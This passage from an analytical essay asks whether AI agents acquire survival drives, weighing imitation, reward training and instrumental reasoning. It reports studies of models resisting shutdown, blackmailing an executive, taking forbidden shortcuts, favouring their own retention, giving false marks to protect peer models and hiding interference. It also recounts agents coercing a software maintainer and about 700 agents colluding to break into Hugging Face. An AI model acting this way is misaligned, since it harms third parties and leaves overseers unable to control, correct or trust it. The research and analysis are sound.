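They also want developers to record which earlier versions each prompt, memory and model came from. These records could help settle the disagreement between Boudry and his critics. If agents without human approval left more descendants than others and became harder to remove with each generation, they would form the kind of ecosystem Müller and his colleagues describe. Boudry's comparison with domestication would hold if people kept choosing which versions survived and troublesome ones died out.

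### Human motives in human text

An AI could also behave as though it had drives even if copies of it never competed. Language models learn mostly from text by people who feared death and wanted things. When a character in a novel discovers poison in his tea, he usually stops drinking it. A model that has learned to continue such stories will make its characters protect themselves.

The same can happen when the model itself is the character. Suppose a prompt describes an AI whose owners plan to replace it, and includes emails about an engineer's secret affair. This reads like the start of a thriller in which the AI is likely to blackmail the engineer. Boudry thinks that most apparent deception by language models arises this way. He cites Séb Krier of Google, who says that a model in a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would say, just as a model in a romance will declare its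 undying love.

A model can beg for its life in one conversation without having a lasting wish to survive, just as an actor can play Macbeth without wanting to be king. In the next conversation, the same model may help plan its own replacement, because its output depends on the context.

An AI agent that is only playing a role can still do real damage, because it may have real passwords. If it deletes the program that would switch it off, the effect is the same whether it wanted to live or was continuing a story. In 2023, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan and two colleagues proposed role-play as a way to understand chatbots. They warned that a system playing someone with a survival instinct could do as much harm as a real person under threat.

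Boudry accepts that such imitation can be worrying but does not call it deception. A moth with false eyes on its wings deceives birds without knowing it, and its genes spread as a result. He argues that a language model already in use gains nothing comparable, because its future does not depend on whether it fools anyone. This definition is reasonable, but people can still lose their savings by believing a chatbot's false statements, whether or not those statements count as deception.

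His claim about the model's future is also too strong. Companies do retrain models they catch deceiving people, as he says, but they can only select against deception they notice. If users prefer a model that flatters them, its lies may make the company more likely to keep it.

Some dangers are less likely if an AI is only imitating a character with drives. A plan that takes months would require the AI to stay in character throughout, and a change of subject may be enough to make it stop. However, an agent that keeps notes can remind itself of the role. If it writes down that its owners are plotting against it and rereads this every day, it may stay in character for as long as it has the notes. Companies also train their models to play one consistent character, the helpful assistant, so a trait that became part of this character would appear in far more conversations than a temporary role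 would.

### Persistence learned from reward

Developers increasingly train agents on long tasks, such as repairing a large program, and reward them for finishing. An agent that gives up at the first error never earns the reward, so this training should make agents more persistent.

Suppose an agent that gets stuck gives up half the time and keeps trying the other half, and that it succeeds 30 per cent of the time when it keeps trying. Success earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. Its average reward when stuck is 0.15, but it averages 0.3 when it keeps trying and 0 when it gives up, so training makes it give up less and less often.

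An AI agent's developers want it to keep trying only for as long as the user wants the job done. But if no user ever cancels a job during training, an agent that would stop when asked earns the same reward as one that would keep going, so training doesn't favor the agent that would stop.

Developers could change this by including cancellations in training. Suppose users cancel one job in ten, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for stopping when told to. An agent that never stops averages 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, while one that stops when told to averages 0.27 + 0.1 = 0.37. Developers could also leave attempts cut short by shutdown out of training, so that the agent does not learn to avoid shutdown. This would be in line with the conditional goals that Boudry favours.

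An agent can learn a different rule from the one its trainers intended if both rules work in training. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported that they had trained an agent to reach a coin in a simple video game, always placing the coin at the far right of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. This happened much less often when they had moved the coin in a small share of the training levels.

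This counts against Boudry's claim that a desire for self-preservation or dominance must come from either direct programming or thousands of generations of blind selection. Nobody programmed the agent to run right for its own sake, and it didn't come from generations of selection. Ordinary training gave it a tendency that continued after it stopped being useful. But running right is very different from a survival instinct, and the agent did nothing to defend its habit.

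The evidence from language models is less direct. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by El and Zou, in which models trained to win an audience's approval also behaved more harmfully in other respects. That year, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also misbehaved outside programming. Most of this wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. Rewarding one behaviour can therefore affect far more than that behaviour, but how far the effect spreads seems to depend on the context in which the model earns the reward.

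On the other side, Boudry cites an article by Will Rinehart, who finds that newer models do better on alignment tests and that competition has given companies reason to improve their methods. If reward training reliably produced strong drives, one might expect the scores to get worse. But a test would not detect excessive persistence if the agent is never told to abandon a half-finished job.

None of this work tests persistence on its own. To do that, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same long tasks, cancel some of the tasks for only one copy, and then compare how readily each copy stops work on unfamiliar tasks. Some agents have interfered with their own shutdown in tests. Reward for completing tasks is one suggested cause, but those tests alone cannot show whether the behavior came from that reward, from imitation, or from ordinary reasoning about the task.

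### How to tell a drive from an instrumental goal

In autumn, a caged robin flutters towards the side of the cage that faces its winter home, though it has plenty of food. The urge to migrate evolved because it kept robins alive, but the caged bird has the urge even when migrating would not help it. Similarly, a drive that a machine acquired might have begun because it helped with tasks, but it would continue when it no longer served any task.

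An instrumental goal of survival should disappear when survival no longer serves the agent's other goals. Suppose an agent's only goal is that somebody gets a cup of coffee, and a faster robot arrives to take over. The agent then has no reason to stay on, and may even have a reason to switch itself off if it is in the way. If it resists anyway, that suggests a survival drive. *The Selfish Machine* similarly calls an AI selfish to the extent that its own continued existence is among its unconditional goals.

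Researchers could vary the situation to find out why an agent resists shutdown.

| Change to the situation | If resistance is instrumental | If it comes from a drive | If it is imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is finished | It stops | It continues | It depends on what the new context suggests |
| A better system takes over the task | It stops | It continues | It depends on how the prompt presents the replacement |
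| The prompt gives the same facts without the drama | It continues | It continues | It weakens or stops |

An agent that fails the test by resisting shutdown after finishing its task may still have no survival drive, because it might have another goal that requires it to stay on. To rule this out, researchers would have to know what that goal was and show that it would be met without the agent. An agent that recognised the test could also accept shutdown just to pass it.

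The cause of the resistance affects what people can do about it. If an agent resists only to get its task done, people can arrange for something else to do the task. That would not help if the agent resists because of a drive, which developers would have to train out of the system.

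## What AI agents have done in tests and incidents

Researchers have tried some of these variations on real models, mostly in simulations. An agent's behavior may result from instrumental reasoning, imitation, an acquired drive or a misunderstanding of what its user wants most. A single act can fit all four explanations, so the most useful experiments compare how often agents do the same thing under different conditions.

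### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025, revised 2026), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs, according to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026).

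In those runs, the researchers had not told the models to accept shutdown. An instruction to do so cut resistance to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. When the researchers added that it should accept shutdown even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 resisted in 67 per cent of runs. Its resistance fell to 2 per cent when they told it that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

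Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind ran a similar test in 2025 with a stricter measure. They counted any response other than immediately asking for the next problem as a failure to comply, even if the model was only trying to hand in its answers early. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs. When they warned it that it must allow a shutdown, it complied in 84 per cent. In the remaining runs, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish the maths or save its work.

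They then told Gemini to put shutdown before every other instruction, but still to ask for the next problem. It complied in all 1,000 runs. With the same instructions, o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting shutdown.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda also tested for a survival drive. They told the models that the machine would be wiped and a newer model would replace them, and all three still obeyed the shutdown order every time. The models also complied every time when the order came after they had handed in their answers. A strong survival drive should have produced resistance in both situations. A thousand runs without resistance make it unlikely that Gemini would resist in more than about 0.3 per cent of such runs, though they do not prove that it never would.

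Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that ambiguous instructions explain much of the original effect. The instructions did not make clear whether allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the maths. That ambiguity can explain why the models put the maths first, but they still had to work out that being shut down would prevent them from finishing it. Ambiguous instructions and instrumental reasoning can therefore both be part of the explanation. Schlatter and colleagues never claimed to have found a survival instinct, and they think much of the resistance came from a push to complete the task.

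Ambiguity is a weaker explanation for Grok 4's behaviour, since it often resisted shutdown even after clear instructions. Its training may have given it an unusually strong tendency to finish tasks, which would be an acquired drive, though not a drive to survive. The test cannot distinguish this from a deliberate judgement that the task mattered more. Imitation may have played a part in Gemini's case. In a third of its failures under the original instructions, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. A model that treats getting round the shutdown as the real challenge may just be doing what it interprets as the user's task.

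Thorstad objects that the study covers only one task, in which no model could do significant harm, and that the problem lies mostly with Grok 4. He thinks the results for most of the other models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. This is too generous to o3 and GPT-5, which resisted nearly every time unless someone told them not to. A user who hasn't thought about shutdown won't give that instruction. But Thorstad is right that a model's refusal to abandon some maths problems is weak evidence of whether it would resist shutdown to continue something catastrophic.

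### Blackmail at a fictional company

In June 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of what they called agentic misalignment. In its best-known scenario, an AI agent handling a company's email learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. The researchers tested 16 models and reported, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that models from every developer did harmful things in at least some cases when this was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

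The researchers varied whether the company's plans conflicted with the agent's assigned goal and whether it faced replacement.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Goal conflict and threat of replacement | Blackmail rates varied between models and reached 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Threat of replacement only | All but one of the models tested still used blackmail in some runs |
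| Goal conflict only | In a separate scenario, every model leaked secret documents to an outsider in some runs |
| Neither | Harmful acts almost disappeared |

The last row shows that the models did not use blackmail just because they had found a secret. A goal conflict alone led to some harm, as instrumental reasoning would predict. The results for replacement alone are harder to explain that way, because the new model would have pursued the same goal. They suggest imitation or a survival drive.

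Critics objected that the researchers had staged the scenario. The emails supplied a villain, a secret and a deadline, and the researchers had deliberately left the agent few harmless ways to achieve its goal. That is a good reason not to treat 96 per cent as a forecast of how often agents will use blackmail at work. It is less clear that the models were only acting out what they had identified as a test. In one version, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was a test. But a model could also write that a situation was real because a character in the story would think so.

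Anthropic's later work gives the best evidence for imitation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude. The researchers also trained a model on documents about how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and on stories about AIs acting well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although none of this material was specifically about blackmail.

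Training the AI on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent, less than the researchers expected. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people about their own moral dilemmas, worked just as well.

Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was a gap in training. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chat, so when the model acted as an agent with email and tools, it imitated how AIs behave in the fiction it had learned from. They found no sign that reward training had made the problem worse. Their results fit the imitation explanation well but don't rule out the alternatives, because better values could also stop an agent from acting on a drive or on ruthless reasoning.

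Later Claude models hardly ever use blackmail in this test. However, Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on very similar scenarios, and that model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations considerably more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A low rate of misbehavior in a well-known test may therefore be weak evidence of how a model behaves in other situations.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for new failures. In one scenario, an AI company plans to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent running the experiment has objected, and its managers have overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 concealed its interference once. The other ten models concealed nothing in 200 runs, though many stopped or changed the experiment and told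 the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of 20 runs.

The agents were obstructing their assigned task, so a push to finish it can't explain these results. They may have acted on a moral objection, or they may have been staying in character, because the scenario gave them a history of objecting. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. The researchers adjusted the scenario until it produced failures, using Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in particular. The rates therefore can't be used to rank the models or to estimate how often they would do this in ordinary use.

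At least one agent has tried to coerce a real person. Lynch and colleagues describe how a volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of software rejected an agent's contribution. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. It may have judged that pressure would work, or it may have copied how people behave in online quarrels, and we can't tell which from one incident.

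### Shortcuts in routine work

*Instrumental Choices*, by Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), tests ten recent models as agents on seven routine jobs, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. The prompts didn't mention the shortcuts, so the agents had to find them while working.

| Job | Shortcut |
|---|---|
| Get an internal ledger through an audit | Draw on a restricted reserve |
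| Keep cloud services running on a short budget | Take credits from another team |
| Submit a computing job before a deadline | Use an account with more privileges |
| Continue a software release during maintenance | Override the maintenance stop |
| Save the progress of an AI training run before a cost limit ends it | Interfere with the cost limit |
| Finish an analysis before its computer is retired | Interfere with the retirement |
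| Pass customer support work on to the next day | Keep hidden notes for later sessions |

Agents use some of these shortcuts to gain resources and others to keep a task going. The shortcuts resemble the behaviour that Bostrom and Russell worry about but are milder, and few concern the agent's own survival.

Each job came in eight versions, and each model did every version three times, which makes 7 × 8 × 10 × 3 = 1,680 runs. A program checked the state of the computer to see whether the agent had taken the shortcut. After the researchers corrected two runs by hand, the count was 86 runs with the shortcut, or 5.1 per cent. The table breaks these down by version. The researchers give the counts for the first and last rows, and the others follow from the differences they report.

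| Version | Cases in 210 runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
| Same, but somebody is watching | 6 | 2.9% |
| Same, but the rule is vague | 14 | 6.7% |
| Same, but success is critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Same, but success is critical and the stakes are existential | 3 | 1.4% |
| Shortcut allowed | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

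#### Why the blocked route matters

Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the agents that success was critical had no effect, and existential stakes had almost none.

This is roughly how agents would behave if they were reasoning instrumentally. When the official route was open, agents succeeded that way about 96 per cent of the time, so a shortcut could add at most about 4 percentage points to their chance of success. That gain might not be worth breaking a rule for, even when the stakes were high. When the official route was blocked, the shortcut was often the only way to succeed. If the agents had been imitating desperate machines from fiction, the dramatic wording should have had more effect.

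In the two versions where the rules allowed the shortcut, the number of cases fell from 17 to 1 when the shortcut was useless. This is evidence against a drive to gather resources or keep things running for its own sake.

The finding about stakes is limited because no test combined high stakes with a blocked route, where stakes should matter most if agents reason instrumentally. The basic version also had only four cases, so the experiment could easily have missed a small increase.

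In 18 cases the rules allowed the shortcut, so taking it was not disobedience. Leaving out both of those versions hardly changes the overall rate, giving 68 cases in 1,260 runs, or 5.4 per cent.

#### Differences between models

Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro account for 57 of the 86 cases. Each took the shortcut in about 17 per cent of its runs, compared with 2.2 per cent for the other eight models together. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The budget, software release and analysis jobs account for 73 of the cases.

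In one run, GLM-5.1 was still 500 credits short after trying the official procedure. It took the credits from another team without approval and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, reported that it needed approval and left the job unfinished. Even with the official route blocked, agents took no shortcut in 173 of 210 runs.

#### What the agents knew

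Misread instructions probably don't explain most of the cases. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed all 86 with help from other AI models, and judged that the agent had taken a shortcut to get the job done in 83. In 74 of these, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the policy or another document that set out the limits. An agent can open a document without understanding it, but the agents usually seem to have given up on the rules rather than failed to notice them.

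The researchers also repeated three of the jobs with the two Gemini models while the official route was blocked. The agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, which could mean that they had misunderstood the rule or given it too little weight. Letting them report that they were stuck, and counting the report as finishing the job, had the same effect. This result favours instrumental reasoning as the explanation, because most of the agents took an honest way to succeed when they had one.

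An acquired drive to finish tasks would produce nearly the same results, because an agent with that drive would also take shortcuts mainly when it could not finish without them. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to include tasks that were no longer of any use to the user, and none of the eight versions did.

The experiment also cannot rule out that the agents suspected a test. The researchers found clear signs of suspicion in only 11 of the 1,680 runs, but an agent may suspect a test without writing that down. The researchers found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users.

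### Judging one's own replacement

A model may have learned in training to deny that it wants to survive, so asking it directly is not much use. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) instead looked for inconsistency in models' judgments. They generated 1,000 cases in which a company must decide whether to replace an AI system with one that scores slightly better on average. Each of 23 models judged every case twice with the same scores, once in the role of the old system and once as the new one.

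The self-preservation rate is the share of cases in which a model voted to keep the old system when playing the old system, but voted to replace it when playing the new one. A model that voted the same way in both roles would score zero, whether it favoured upgrades or thought them not worth the trouble. A model that voted at random would score 25 per cent, but it would also vote for the other system in both roles in another 25 per cent of cases, which the real models very rarely did.

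Thirteen of the 23 models scored above 40 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 3.5 per cent, and a version of Grok 4 without extended reasoning had the highest, at 77.7 per cent. GPT-5.2 was less consistent than the older GPT-5.1, scoring 61 per cent compared with 20 per cent. Models playing the old system tended to bring up risks and switching costs that the case did not mention, then dismissed the same costs when playing the new one.

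The researchers also had models judge the cases as outsiders. When the new system was only slightly better, the outsiders mostly preferred to keep the old one, so some reluctance to switch was reasonable. As the new system's advantage grew, the outsiders came to favour it sooner than models playing the old system did.

Imitation is a strong candidate explanation for these results. In the test, each model was told which side it was on. A model that responded by arguing for that side, as a lawyer argues for a client, would score highly without any wish to survive. Instrumental reasoning is a weaker explanation, because the models had no unfinished task that replacement would interrupt.

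Clearer instructions reduced resistance, but not always by enough. When researchers told one Qwen model to accept replacement, its rate of resistance fell from 77 to 32 per cent. The rate for a version of the same model that reasons at length before answering fell from 33 to 3 per cent. The first model's remaining resistance might come from an acquired drive, or from playing a role too persistently.

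Both models also resisted less when the researchers described the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one. Migliarini and colleagues take this as a sign that models object to a break in their identity. But a company would usually find it easier to switch to a new version of its existing system, so ordinary reasoning about the difficulty of switching could also explain the result.

A low score isn't always a sign of good judgement. In a follow-up with real test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, including some with worse results. It may have been deferring to whichever system challenged it, which would also produce a low score.

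### Protecting other models

Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would protect one another in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*. An agent had to assess another model's work or manage files that included that model's weights, and doing the job properly would lead to the other model being shut down or deleted. All eight models sometimes misbehaved to prevent this, for example by giving false marks. The rate of misbehaviour reached 99 per cent in some conditions and was higher when the two models had worked well together before.

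Song says in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompt did not mention protecting the other model, and that the agents learned about their relationship with it from documents they found while working. Reasoning about the assigned task does not explain their behavior well, because they did the task badly in order to protect the other model.

It is more plausible that the models were imitating human writing, which is full of loyalty to colleagues. Duke University's *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026) mentions another possibility, that models generalized their safety training against causing harm too broadly and treated deleting an AI as a harm. The researchers also suggested "AI solidarity" as a possible cause, according to Fortune (2026).

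A later experiment makes solidarity among AIs less likely. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication of the study, confirmed that five models favoured their peers, especially friendly ones. It then replaced the AI under assessment with a human employee who would lose her job if she got a low mark. The four models tested this way protected the human about as much as the AI, much as a teacher might raise a mark to save a pupil from expulsion. The experiment found no sign of a special loyalty to machines, though the samples were small enough to hide modest differences.

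Misread instructions are also an unlikely explanation for at least one model in the replication, Kimi K2.5. In 99 per cent of the cases in which it misbehaved, its written reasoning included an acknowledgement of the conflict with its instructions and a justification. However, another AI model classified the reasoning, and written reasoning does not always accurately show why a model acted.

More time to reason increased the protective behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, so models may show this behaviour for different reasons. A general reluctance to cause harm, an acquired drive to protect others, and a well-learned habit of writing about loyal colleagues would look alike in these tests.

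### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers, and broke into its systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out while taking part in a test of their hacking abilities, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

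In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks their main aim was to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

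The immediate harm was a break-in at an outside company, not an attempt to take control from people. The break-in was still more serious than anything in the simulations, because the victim was real and OpenAI did not stop the attack while it was happening. OpenAI afterwards paused some of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

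If METR is right about the aim, instrumental reasoning is the most natural explanation, because an agent that knows how a test awards points can use that knowledge to score higher.

An acquired drive could also have led to the attack. Training that rewards high scores might teach an agent to investigate the scoring whenever it can, even when this would not help. The attack alone can't show whether the agent had such a drive, because it happened under only one set of conditions. Researchers could give similar agents a test in which knowing how the scoring worked could not improve their results, and see whether they still investigated it.

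The agents may also have attacked Hugging Face partly because they misread their instructions. A hacking test asks agents to break into systems, so an agent could mistake a real company for a permitted target. Investigators cannot tell from the number of agents involved whether those agents knew that Hugging Face was off limits. Investigators would have to compare the agents' instructions with what the agents wrote before and during the attack.

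Unlike in the blackmail tests, the agents here could copy one another as well as characters in fiction. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* notes that they took unauthorised actions to help other agents. Once a few had started, their messages may have made the attack look like part of the job. The 700 agents therefore did not decide independently, and a mistake or a bad idea in one of them could have spread to hundreds. About 500 agents did not join, and knowing why would help to explain why the others did.
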